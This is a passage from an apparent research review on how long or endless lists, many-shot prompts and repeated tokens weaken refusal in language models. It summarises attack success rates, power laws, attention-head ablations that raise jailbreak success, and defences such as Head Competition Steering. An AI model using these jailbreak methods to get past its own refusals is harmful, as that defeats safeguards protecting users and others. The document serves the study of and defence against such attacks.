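*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides the strongest evidence against a purely shallow view. A model's internal state distinguished harmful from harmless responses more clearly as the text went on, so some safety-related information persists well beyond the first few tokens. However, this distinction was clear only when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn, and much less clear at the ordinary words of the response. The model may well contain the information without it affecting the next word.

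The depth of safety alignment also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that, between token positions 20 and 100, suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. The finding that alignment is shallow therefore applies to particular models and may not hold for newer ones.

### Repeated chances to refuse

A long list gives the model many occasions to stop. Let h_n be the chance that it refuses at item n, given that it has not refused earlier. The chance of no refusal through item N is

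(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_N).

In a hypothetical example, a model with a 5% chance of refusing at each item completes a 20-item list about 36% of the time. If the chance is instead 5% divided by the item's position in the list, it falls to 0.25% by the twentieth item, and the model completes the list about 83% of the time.

Whether a model eventually refuses on an endless list depends on how fast its chance of refusal falls. If the chance stays at 5% per item, refusal is more likely than not by item 14 and certain eventually. If the chance at item n is 5% divided by n, refusal is still certain eventually, but it takes more than half a million items to become more likely than not. If the chance is 5% divided by n², about 92% of lists would run forever without a refusal. In general, refusal is certain only if the sum of the chances, h₁ + h₂ + …, grows without limit or one of them is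 100%.

The jailbreak succeeds only if the list also names a colour. Suppose the model refuses at 5% of entries and names a colour in 2% of the rest. The chance that a colour appears before a refusal is about 23% over 26 entries and 28% on an endless list. Making the list endless adds little here because the model usually refuses first. If the model stopped refusing after the first few entries, a long enough list would almost certainly name a colour.

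This calculation resembles the one for sampling responses to a single request many times. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) studied how the attack success rate grows when an attacker sends the same prompt repeatedly. If one response is safe with probability p, then k independent responses are all safe, and the attack fails, with probability p^k.

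Averaging over different requests changes the shape of the curve. If every request had a 50% chance of a safe response, the chance of 20 safe responses in a row would be about one in a million. If the chances were instead spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average would be 1/(k + 1), or about 5% for 20 responses, because some requests almost always get a safe response. Halder and colleagues derive a general form for large k:

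average chance that all k responses are safe ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

The constant C sets the overall level, and ν reflects how many requests are close to the safest. When some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the average falls slowly, as a power of k. When adversarial text in the prompt leaves even the safest request with some risk, μ is positive and the average falls exponentially. The researchers found both patterns in open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the clean power law and suggests that the switch to exponential behaviour may reflect the limited size of the test sets.

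These results do not carry over to the items in one response. Each new sample starts from the same prompt and gives the model another chance to refuse at the opening, but an attacker can ignore every refusal and keep one success, so extra samples always help the attacker. In a list, each new item follows all the earlier ones and a refusal normally ends the list, so extra items also give the model more chances to stop.

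Averaging across lists can be misleading. Suppose half of all lists have a 10% chance of refusal at every item and the other half have none. The average chance is 5% at the first item but only about 1.2% at the twentieth, because most of the lists that could end in refusal have already done so. Someone looking only at the averages might conclude that the pattern had gradually weakened refusal, although the chance had not changed within any list. Running the same list many times would help to show whether the chance of refusal falls within a list or only in the average.

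The formula's main weakness is that it explains nothing by itself, since some set of values for h_n will fit any record of refusals. It is still useful for comparing the other explanations, because they imply different values. Shallow alignment, for example, implies that refusal is likely at the start of a harmful reply and unlikely afterwards.

### Where the predictions differ

| Explanation | More items in the prompt | More items in the response | Type of index | No stated end |
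|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Refusal becomes less likely, at no specified rate | Same | Matters if it makes a break less natural | Refusal becomes less likely, because there is no natural place to stop |
| Mismatched generalisation | Little effect, unless length itself is unfamiliar | Same | Unfamiliar types are riskier | Matters only if safety training lacked endless tasks |
| Bayesian inference | S-shaped rise, if the items favour the unwanted content | No change on average | Matters only if it changes the evidence in each item | No effect, unless the wording is itself evidence |
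| Shallow alignment | Little effect, because the reply still has a fresh start | Refusal drops after the first few tokens, then stays low | No effect | No effect beyond a longer reply |
| Repeated chances | No prediction | More chances both to refuse and to slip | No prediction | Depends on how fast the chance of refusal falls |

The Bayesian and shallow-alignment explanations disagree most clearly about how the result depends on who writes the items. Suppose the user writes the entries from A to K, each with a colour, and asks only for L. On the Bayesian explanation, the eleven entries are strong evidence that each entry in the list has a colour, so a colour should be likely for L. Shallow alignment favours refusal, because it holds that refusal is strongest at the very start of the reply, where L falls. If the model writes all twelve entries itself, the predictions reverse, because its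 own entries add no evidence on average and L comes late in the reply. Most experiments on pattern length put the items in the prompt, so they test the Bayesian prediction more directly than the shallow-alignment one.

Varying the type of index could isolate the effect of mismatched generalisation. A researcher might keep the entries the same but replace the letters with numbers, and then with an order that seldom appears in lists, such as the names of the chemical elements. If safety training covered ordinary lists but not unusual ones, the model should refuse less often as the index becomes less familiar. The model must still be able to follow the index, because a weaker model might lose its place and never reach the relevant entry, which could be mistaken for safe behaviour.

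A researcher could test whether endlessness itself matters by comparing refusal rates at the same entry, say the twentieth, in lists with and without a stated end. The competing-objectives explanation predicts fewer refusals at that entry when the list has no end. The Bayesian and shallow explanations predict no difference, except for any effect of what the word "forever" suggests about the kind of text. If the refusal rates matched at the twentieth entry but the endless list produced more colours overall, its extra length would be enough to explain the difference.

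## Experiments that vary the length of a pattern

Researchers have studied pattern length mainly by adding examples to the prompt and checking whether the model copies them in its next answer. Early studies used a handful of examples. In April 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and several other organisations, tried hundreds. Their paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, reports the first systematic measurements of how this kind of jailbreak depends on the number of examples, or "shots".

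### Results with hundreds of examples

Each prompt contained a series of exchanges in which an assistant behaved badly, followed by a new question. Anil and colleagues tested three kinds of bad behaviour: answering questions that break AI providers' usage policies, giving yes-or-no answers that suggest traits such as psychopathy, and insulting someone who has asked an ordinary question. For the policy-breaking questions, Claude 2.0 classified each response as a refusal or as potentially harmful. Its classifications matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test responses.

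Claude 2.0 was also the main model under test. Its attack success rates on the policy-breaking questions were:

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A judge that errs on 2% of responses can't reliably distinguish the rates in the first row from zero, but the later increases are far too large for judging errors to explain. The longest prompts were about 70,000 tokens long, and Anil and colleagues saw no plateau, although the discrimination rate rose by only three percentage points over the last step.

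The number of examples needed varied greatly with the behaviour. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about eight examples, but needed about 256 to do so more than 90% of the time. On the psychopathy questions, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B all gave the unwanted answer nearly every time with enough examples, usually around 128. This was the only test that compared all five models, and it asked for only a yes or no. It is good evidence that models from different developers adopt a pattern, but weaker evidence that they would all write out dangerous instructions.

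### The power law

A success rate reveals little when almost every attempt fails. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful answer, which can rise well before the model starts to give such answers. They found that it followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K.

Here n is the number of examples, P is the probability of the answer after those examples, and E is the average over many questions. The left-hand side, the negative log-probability, is zero when the model is certain to give the answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. K is the lower limit that the curve approaches, C is the curve's height above K with one example, and α sets how quickly the curve falls.

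If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(negative log-probability) = log C − α × log n.

When K is zero, this is a straight line with slope −α on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Each doubling of the number of examples, for instance, divides the negative log-probability by a constant factor. The line levels off if K is above zero.

With the invented values C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the negative log-probability:

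| Examples | Negative log-probability | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

The line on the logarithmic graph is straight throughout, so the trend does not change between four and 64 examples, where the probability seems to rise suddenly. If K were 0.7 instead of zero, the probability could not exceed about 50%, however many examples the prompt contained.

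The formula gives an infinite value for a prompt with no examples. Anil and colleagues found that a modified version, which stays finite in that case, fitted some of their data better. They acknowledge that its extra parameter may account for the improvement.

The power law describes an answer's negative log-probability, not the attack success rate. The negative log-probability is summed over all the answer's tokens, and for the policy-breaking questions the totals were in the hundreds, so any one exact answer was extremely unlikely even when Claude 2.0 often gave some harmful answer. Conversely, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that harmful answers became steadily more probable in Llama-3.1-8B as the number of examples grew, while the success rate stayed close to zero at most lengths.

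*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same power law in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. This replication supports the formula, but a falling curve does not show that the model would comply with many harmful requests.

### Harmless tasks and larger models

Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when they tested the base model for Claude 2.0 on six sets of harmless questions, covering logic, trivia and common sense. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, therefore describes the jailbreak as a special case of in-context learning. If that is right, a developer may struggle to remove the weakness without making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples. But the similar curves only suggest a shared mechanism, since different processes can produce power laws.

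The researchers also worked out how such a law could arise in a much simplified transformer. In this toy model, one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, averages what it collects from each example. Their illustration pairs things with their colours, such as "banana" with "yellow" and "grass" with "green", and ends with "sky". If vᵢ is the contribution of example i, the head passes on

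hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n.

As n grows, the average converges and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The gap between the expected success rate and its limit also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with α = 1.

Anil and colleagues treat the continuation of a repeated token as a special case of this toy model. But when every item is identical, the average stays the same as items are added, so averaging gives no reason for a longer run to have a stronger effect. A second process in the model could still strengthen the pattern, because the head attends less to the start of the text as the sequence grows. The researchers left tests of both processes in real models to future work.

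Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, because α was larger. With the invented values above, it takes 64 examples to bring the negative log-probability down from 8 to 1. If α were 0.75 instead of 0.5, it would take only 16. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, however, Anil and colleagues could fit results on factual questions and school mathematics with a formula in which α was the same at every size and larger models only started from a lower negative log-probability.

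### Number, length, topic and harmfulness

Adding examples also makes the prompt longer, so the 2024 success rates do not show whether the number of examples or the length of the prompt matters. Kim and colleagues separated the two by filling about 128,000 tokens with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. They tested six main models from the Llama and Qwen families on 50 clearly harmful questions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

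The researchers concluded that total length matters most. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this conclusion well. When the prompt contained 128 examples, the success rate was 92% with long examples, 4% with medium ones and 2% with short ones. The results for Llama-3.1-70B fit less well, with rates of 88%, 4% and 68% in the same order. The other four models never exceeded 15% at the full length with any of the example lengths, so the large jump there came from two of the six models.

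Success often peaked after a few examples, fell as the prompt grew, and in some models rose again near the limit. These tests included a separate jailbreak instruction, which complicates the comparison with the 2024 study. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with a neutral instruction, the early peak disappeared and no model's success rate exceeded 10% before the prompt reached its full length. At full length, the rate reached 92% for Qwen2.5-7B and 78% for Llama-3.1-70B but remained at zero for the two smaller Llama models.

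Kim and colleagues also argue that the examples need not be harmful. At shorter lengths, harmless examples often worked as well as harmful ones or better, particularly in the Llama models. With the longest prompts, content did matter for Llama-3.1-70B. The attack succeeded 33% of the time with harmless examples, 68% with an even mixture and 85% with harmful examples. But it also succeeded 76% of the time with questions and answers made of meaningless filler text, which is hard to explain as copying a harmful pattern.

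The results of these experiments plausibly reflect both in-context learning from the examples and a general weakening of refusal in very long prompts. Refusal may weaken because safety training included few texts of that length. Kim and colleagues found some support for in-context learning in the untuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which became more vulnerable after harmful examples but not after harmless ones. In the tuned model, this difference reversed.

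The tests with repeated examples are the closest to an endless repetition, because they filled the prompt with copies of the same few exchanges. In the Llama models, repeated examples consistently had a higher success rate than varied harmful ones. But a longer repetition doesn't always weaken refusal. As the prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from no examples to 512, the success rate rose from 14% to 31% with varied harmful examples, but fell from 14% to under 1% with repeated harmful ones. The fall is consistent with the view that a copy adds no new evidence about what kind of text the model is reading, though that view does not explain why the rate ended below its starting point.

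The studies also disagree about the effect of the examples' topic. Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 questions about deception after showing it examples from other categories. Examples about discrimination alone had little effect, whereas a wide mixture worked about as well as examples about deception. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for mixed examples over single-topic ones. They suggest that the source of the examples may explain the difference, since they used public datasets and Anil and colleagues used newly generated text. The jailbreak instruction in Kim and colleagues' prompts may also have hidden an effect of topic.

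*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* reports results closer to those of the original study. Attacks succeeded more often when the prompt contained more examples, when a larger share of the examples were harmful, and when those examples were more harmful. This study used multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, and much shorter prompts than Kim and colleagues used. The harmfulness of the examples may therefore matter most in short prompts, where length alone has not yet weakened refusal.

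### Newer models

The same 2026 study tested the most recent commercial models in this group of experiments. Four harmful examples raised the success rate from 15.8% to 33.6% in GPT-5.4 and from 19.7% to 39.3% in Gemini-3.5. Both models answered a sizeable share of requests with no examples, so these figures are not comparable with those for Claude 2.0, whose success rates started near zero. Four examples are too few to show whether a power law holds in these models.

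The study's four Qwen3-VL models allow a rough comparison by size. With the examples added, the attack's success rate rose from 38.2% to 54.9% in the smallest model and from 22.8% to 45.9% in the largest. The odds of success roughly doubled in the smallest model and nearly tripled in the largest, which agrees with the finding that bigger models learn more from each example. But the largest model was safer than the smallest both before and after the examples, so a model can respond more to a pattern and still be safer overall.

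*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) found that long runs of harmful examples still worked on both open and commercial models. The weakness therefore persists in models later than the 2023 ones in which Anil and colleagues measured it, although its size depends heavily on the model and the test.

### When the model writes the pattern itself

In all these experiments, the prompt supplied the pattern and the researchers scored only the answer that followed. In an endless list, the model writes most of the entries, so applying the results there assumes that the model's own entries influence it the same way a user's examples do.

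Even if they do, the effect may not help the jailbreak. A many-shot prompt consists of bad examples from the start, but a list the model writes itself may begin with harmless entries. Such a list might drift towards forbidden content only if the model slipped early or the user began it with unwanted entries.

*LongProc* (2025) offers some evidence about how models behave over long outputs by testing them on harmless procedures that require many entries in order. If the chance of an error were the same at every entry, the chance of a fully correct output would shrink by a constant factor with each entry, just as the chance of no refusal does when the refusal rate is constant. A graph of the logarithm of accuracy against length would then be a straight line.

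The researchers drew that line from each model's accuracy at about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and compared it with accuracy on longer outputs. Accuracy generally fell below the line, so the error rate per entry rose with length. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro on two of the tasks, where errors accumulated at a constant rate. The rise elsewhere could mean that early mistakes caused later ones or that longer procedures were harder to follow. These errors also differ from failures to refuse, since a model can lose its place in the alphabet without naming a colour.

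*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a theory of the first possibility. It separates the error a model makes at each step from drift, which is the distance between the text written so far and a correct reference text. Once there is drift, the model is continuing text that is already wrong, which can amplify later errors. If the distance includes only differences in meaning, a harmless rewording causes no drift. Drift begins when the model has written something whose meaning prevents a return to the correct text.

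On this theory, whether the colour list describes a lemon as "sour" or "sharp-tasting" would make no difference to later entries, but calling it "yellow" might. However, an open-ended list has no single correct continuation, so a researcher applying the theory would have to choose a standard, such as a list without colours, and then test whether one departure from it made the next more likely.

The repeated-word experiments on ChatGPT and Gemini 1.5 Pro are more direct evidence because the models wrote the sequence themselves. Both models eventually broke the pattern, so a self-written pattern does not necessarily grow stronger with every item. However, a list that requires a new entry each time may behave differently from one repeated word.

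The general weakening that Kim and colleagues found in very long prompts is even less likely to matter for an ordinary list. At ten tokens an entry, a list would need about 12,800 entries to reach 128,000 tokens, and limits on reply length would normally stop it long before then.

None of these studies varied whether the sequence had an end, so separating the effect of endlessness from that of length would require comparing lists with and without a stated end. Another experiment could test whether it matters who wrote the earlier entries. A researcher would let the colour-shy model write fifty entries, then create a second version with another writer's entries in the same place in the reply, mentioning colours equally often. If the model named a colour equally often at entry 51 in both versions, there would be better reason to apply the many-shot results to lists that a model writes for itself.

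## Experiments inside the model

Researchers can read and change the numbers inside an open model while it runs. They have used this to trace how models continue sequences, to find components that help or hinder one continuation jailbreak, and to explain part of why long repetition makes models diverge. The models studied were fairly small, and none of the experiments used an endless list as a jailbreak.

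### How attention heads continue a sequence

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the text. Each layer of the model adds to these hidden states, partly through its attention heads. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. At every position, a head collects information from the current token and the earlier ones:

output at position i = W × (aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ).

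Here vⱼ is the information the head takes from position j, aᵢⱼ is the weight it gives that position, and W converts the result into the format of the hidden state. For each position i, the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 over all j.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies attention heads that continue repeated sequences. An induction head gives most of its attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more likely to come next. The researchers identify these heads by giving the model a random series of tokens twice. The model can't predict a random series from its training data, so it has to use the first copy to predict the second.

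When a model reads the sequence "cup, spoon, plate, cup, spoon", with each word as one token, a previous-token head in an early layer adds information to each position about the word just before it. The hidden state at "plate" therefore records that "spoon" came before. At the second "spoon", an induction head in a later layer compares the current word with these records and finds a match at "plate". It copies "plate" to the current position, which raises that word's score as the next token. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model made only of attention heads, but the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

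When the sequence is just "lamp, lamp, lamp", every earlier "lamp" was followed by another, so the same circuit makes another "lamp" more likely, and nothing in the circuit signals when to stop.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. In small models, they had causal evidence, because in-context learning dropped sharply when they switched the heads off. In large models, they relied mainly on correlations, such as induction heads appearing at the same point in training as in-context learning suddenly improved.

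Later results suggest that how much models rely on induction heads depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance when their induction heads were switched off, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave 12 models ten worked examples of ordinary language tasks. Accuracy depended mostly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the demonstrated task. In models with more than a billion parameters, switching off induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as switching off random heads.

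Continuing a repeated word therefore likely depends on induction heads. Continuing a list of objects with descriptions probably depends more on function-vector heads, because each entry has to be new but of the same kind.

Continuing the index of such a list requires a mechanism other than copying, since "C" does not appear in "A, B". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "A" into "B" and "1" into "2", in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. These heads also helped to predict the next number in numbered lists found in ordinary text. In one model, the representations of "2", "32", "February" and "second" shared a feature, so part of the mechanism seems to track position in a sequence, regardless of which sequence it is.

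Gould and colleagues counted Monday as the successor of Sunday but gave Z no successor, so their test does not cover an alphabet that restarts at A. The mechanism also varies between models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared three models of about a billion parameters that continued such sequences equally well. In one model, the leading candidate head relied mainly on the previous token, not the current one.

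None of this work measured refusal. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a theory that induction heads come to dominate next-token scores during repetition, outweighing the contributions of other heads. If those other heads included the ones responsible for refusal, a long repetition would weaken refusal. But the theory was meant to explain repetitive output, and its application to refusal would need a separate test.

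### Safety heads and continuation heads

Deng and colleagues studied refusal directly in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by comparing two prompts that contained the same harmful request and the same cue to continue. In the clean prompt, the cue was inside the user's message, and the models usually refused. In the jailbreak prompt, the cue came after the message, and the attack success rate rose substantially in both models.

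To find the heads responsible, the researchers used path patching. They ran the model on both prompts, then ran it again with one head's output swapped for its output in the other run. If the swap changes the model's predictions, that head helps to cause the difference between the two prompts. They measured the change with D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Qi and colleagues also used:

patching effect = D(clean ‖ jailbreak) − D(clean ‖ patched).

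Suppose the colour-shy model declines to name a colour 90% of the time under the clean prompt and 20% of the time under the jailbreak prompt. The researchers restore one head to its clean output during the jailbreak run, and the model declines 50% of the time. If declining and answering are the only two outcomes, the divergence from the clean run falls from 1.15 to 0.37. The patching effect is this drop of 0.78, so restoring one head removes about two-thirds of the divergence.

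The example puts clean outputs into the jailbreak run because the formula makes sense only in that direction. The paper's text describes the reverse. If jailbreak outputs went into the clean run, a head that did nothing would leave the clean predictions unchanged and receive the highest possible score. The description may just be a slip, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to establish which direction was used.

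In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, most heads had little effect on average over 100 samples. The influential ones were concentrated in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. Deng and colleagues then switched off each of the ten highest-scoring heads by setting its output to zero. They called a head a safety head if the jailbreak succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the jailbreak succeeded less often. One of their main examples of a continuation head is in layer 13, outside both ranges.

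They also tested groups of heads on three published sets of harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figures are success rates for the jailbreak prompt on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat:

| Change to the model | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Three safety heads amplified fivefold | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Three safety heads switched off | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
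| Three continuation heads amplified fivefold | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Three continuation heads switched off | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Three random heads switched off | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |

The effects were in the expected direction on all three sets, and random heads made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the chosen heads matter.

The jump from 16.0% to 64.2% shows how large an effect a head can have when its output is multiplied by five. But this takes the output well outside its normal range, so the jump doesn't show how much the head contributes in an ordinary jailbreak. Switching heads off is a better guide to that contribution. Without the three continuation heads, the jailbreak kept between 70% and 77% of its success, depending on the set of requests, so most of its success must come from other parts of the model.

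The name "continuation head" also implies more than the test established. It refers to any influential head whose removal makes the jailbreak less successful, but such a head might equally help the model follow instructions or keep to a particular format. Deng and colleagues do not report whether these heads help the model continue a harmless count.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same opposition between the two kinds of head, but its safety heads seemed to serve a different function. In a separate test, the researchers asked each model whether a request was harmful, where "yes" was the correct answer for harmful ones. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat recognised 89.0% of the harmful requests normally, 51.5% with its safety heads off, and 96.2% with them amplified fivefold. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recognised 97.1% with or without its safety heads, but only 44.6% with them amplified fivefold.

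Deng and colleagues conclude that the heads mainly recognise harm in LLaMA and mainly carry out refusals in Qwen, where a stronger tendency to refuse would produce more "no" answers. The LLaMA result supports this well, but the drop in Qwen could also mean that fivefold amplification disrupted the model.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found the important heads in a different place. They tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with several kinds of jailbreak, including long runs of examples. They calculated a refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's hidden states on harmful and harmless requests, and then traced which heads contributed to it. From roughly 10,000 attack samples, they kept those where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak version, which left 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

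The heads that successful jailbreaks suppressed were mostly in the first four layers. Artificially suppressing eight of them raised the success rate on plain harmful requests from about zero to 81.6% in Llama-2 and 95.0% in Llama-3. Other heads, mostly in the middle layers, kept responding strongly even when the jailbreak succeeded.

This does not contradict the earlier map. Yin and colleagues sorted only the heads in the first 15 layers of Llama-2 (layers 0 to 14), so they could not have found influential heads in layers 15 to 17 or 25 to 27. They also measured each head's contribution at the end of the request, whereas path patching measures the effect on the output. Neither study supports the idea of a single safety switch, and *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no one head or attention layer that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model needed in order to refuse.

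### Head Competition Steering

If two groups of heads push in opposite directions, a developer could strengthen one and counteract the other. Deng and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Head Competition Steering, or HCS. For every new token, the model processes the text three times. The base run is normal, the safety run amplifies the safety heads threefold, and the continuation run amplifies the continuation heads threefold. Each run gives every possible next token a score, z, and the method combines the three:

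z_HCS = z_base + α × (z_safety − z_cont).

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. Suppose the colour-shy model is about to answer a question about lemons, and consider two possible openings, with invented scores and α = 2:

| Opening | Base run | Safety run | Continuation run | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" | 5.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| "Sorry" | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 6.4 |

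Without the method, the model would write "Yellow". "Sorry" scores higher in the safety run than in the continuation run, so the combined scores lead the model to write "Sorry" instead. A token with the same score in both runs keeps its base score, so in principle the method does not change ordinary text.

The method takes a lot of computation because it requires three runs per token. To avoid the repeated runs, Deng and colleagues used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. They collected the steered model's replies to AdvBench requests, then trained a small set of extra weights so that the original model's probabilities matched the steered ones at each token of the reply. The distilled model needs only one run per token.

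They compared both versions with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. MMLU tests broad knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Lower figures are better in the first two columns, and higher figures are better in the last two.

| Model | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 26.0% | 58.0% | 47.1% | 31.6% |
| with HCS | 11.0% | 10.0% | 48.1% | 29.8% |
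| distilled from HCS | 9.0% | 12.0% | 47.7% | 31.4% |
| with ordinary fine-tuning | 8.0% | 10.0% | 44.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.0% | 68.0% | 74.1% | 72.5% |
| with HCS | 9.0% | 7.0% | 71.8% | 61.6% |
| distilled from HCS | 8.0% | 5.0% | 74.1% | 71.9% |
| with ordinary fine-tuning | 18.0% | 11.0% | 70.6% | 59.2% |

On LLaMA, ordinary fine-tuning resisted the jailbreak about as well as HCS did but reduced general ability more. On Qwen, HCS gave better protection but lowered the IFEval score by 10.9 points. Distillation recovered nearly all of that loss. Deng and colleagues suggest that repeated intervention can make the steered model's writing unstable, and that a model that has learned the same preference avoids this problem.

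The choice of heads mattered for safety. Steering with random heads instead lowered the success rate on MaliciousInstruct by only five points for LLaMA and one for Qwen. It still lowered Qwen's IFEval score by 7.4 points, so steering itself seems to cause much of the damage to instruction-following.

The reported gains are probably a little optimistic, because Deng and colleagues chose the best of four values of α for each model on JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct, the same two sets they used for their final results. A higher α was not always safer. On JailbreakBench, raising it from 2 to 4 increased the attack success rate against Qwen from 9% to 18%. None of the four metrics directly measures how often the steered models refuse harmless requests, which matters because the method adds weight to refusal at every token.

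### Why repeated words disrupt a model

An induction head should keep a repeated word going indefinitely, yet ChatGPT and other models eventually stopped repeating it. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a disproportionate share of attention. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere, and the first token receives it. Earlier research had linked these sinks to a model's ability to write fluently.

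Yona and colleagues found that the model creates a sink in two stages. The first attention layer marks the first token. A few neurons in an early layer (in one model, a single neuron) then respond to the mark by adding very large values to that token's hidden state. These values attract attention in later layers.

The confusion begins with how LLaMA-2 identifies the first token. Attention heads in its first layer tend to put weight on tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so all the weight falls on the token itself. This produces a distinctive output, which in effect signals that the text has only one token.

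A long run of identical tokens looks almost the same to this layer. If every position contains "lamp", each contributes the same information, v, and a weighted average of identical values is just v. The word's place in the text doesn't help, because these models use position to set the weights and leave v unchanged. The words before the run do make a difference at first, but it shrinks as the run grows. For a model with one layer, Yona and colleagues prove that the difference between the attention output for a long run and for a single "lamp" is at most

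2 × r × k × e^δ / n.

Here n is the number of copies, k is the number of tokens before the run, r is the largest size of any v, and δ is a constant that depends on the model. Doubling the number of copies halves this limit. The result extends to models with many layers, where the final "lamp" in a long enough run becomes indistinguishable from a "lamp" on its own.

The proof strengthens a suggestion by Anil and colleagues, who had noted that attention to the start of the text declines in their toy model as a sequence grows. The convergence depends on the tokens being identical, so the proof supports the suggestion only in that case.

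When LLaMA-2 processes repeated tokens as if they were first tokens, the same neurons add large values to the tokens' hidden states, which turns the tokens into false sinks. These sinks draw attention away from the rest of the text, and the model diverges. Yona and colleagues switched off the neurons they had identified in LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral, and the unusually large values fell in all four models. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM. When the input was a single token repeated many times, the hidden states became nearly uniform in size, and every position behaved like a sink.

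The explanation could account for why the amount of text ChatGPT leaked depended on the repeated word. In LLaMA-2, the head that marks the first token differs from word to word, and some words create no false sinks however often they are repeated. The same may be true of ChatGPT, but researchers outside OpenAI can't inspect its internal states to check.

False sinks may explain why a model stops following the sequence, but Yona and colleagues say they do not know how this leads it to leak memorised text. Their main example of leakage, from an open model called Pythia-12b, resembles a web page in the training data but does not match it word for word. It would not have met the standard of 50 identical tokens that Nasr and colleagues used for ChatGPT.

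The proposed repair changes the output of a single neuron. It records the neuron's value at the second token, where there is normally no sink, and copies that value to every later position, so the first token keeps its sink and the repeated tokens cannot create new ones. On five standard tests in each of three models, scores changed by between −1.83 and +0.97 points. Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, although Mistral's scores fell slightly on all five tests. They illustrate the repair with a few sample outputs but do not report how often it prevents divergence. They acknowledge that it does not remove the underlying weakness, because any transformer of this design has trouble telling long runs of identical tokens apart.

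### From these experiments to an endless list

The repeated-word mechanism probably does not apply to lists. The words keep changing in "A is for apron, B is for bucket", and the numbers change even in a bare count, so there is no reason to expect the hidden states to converge.

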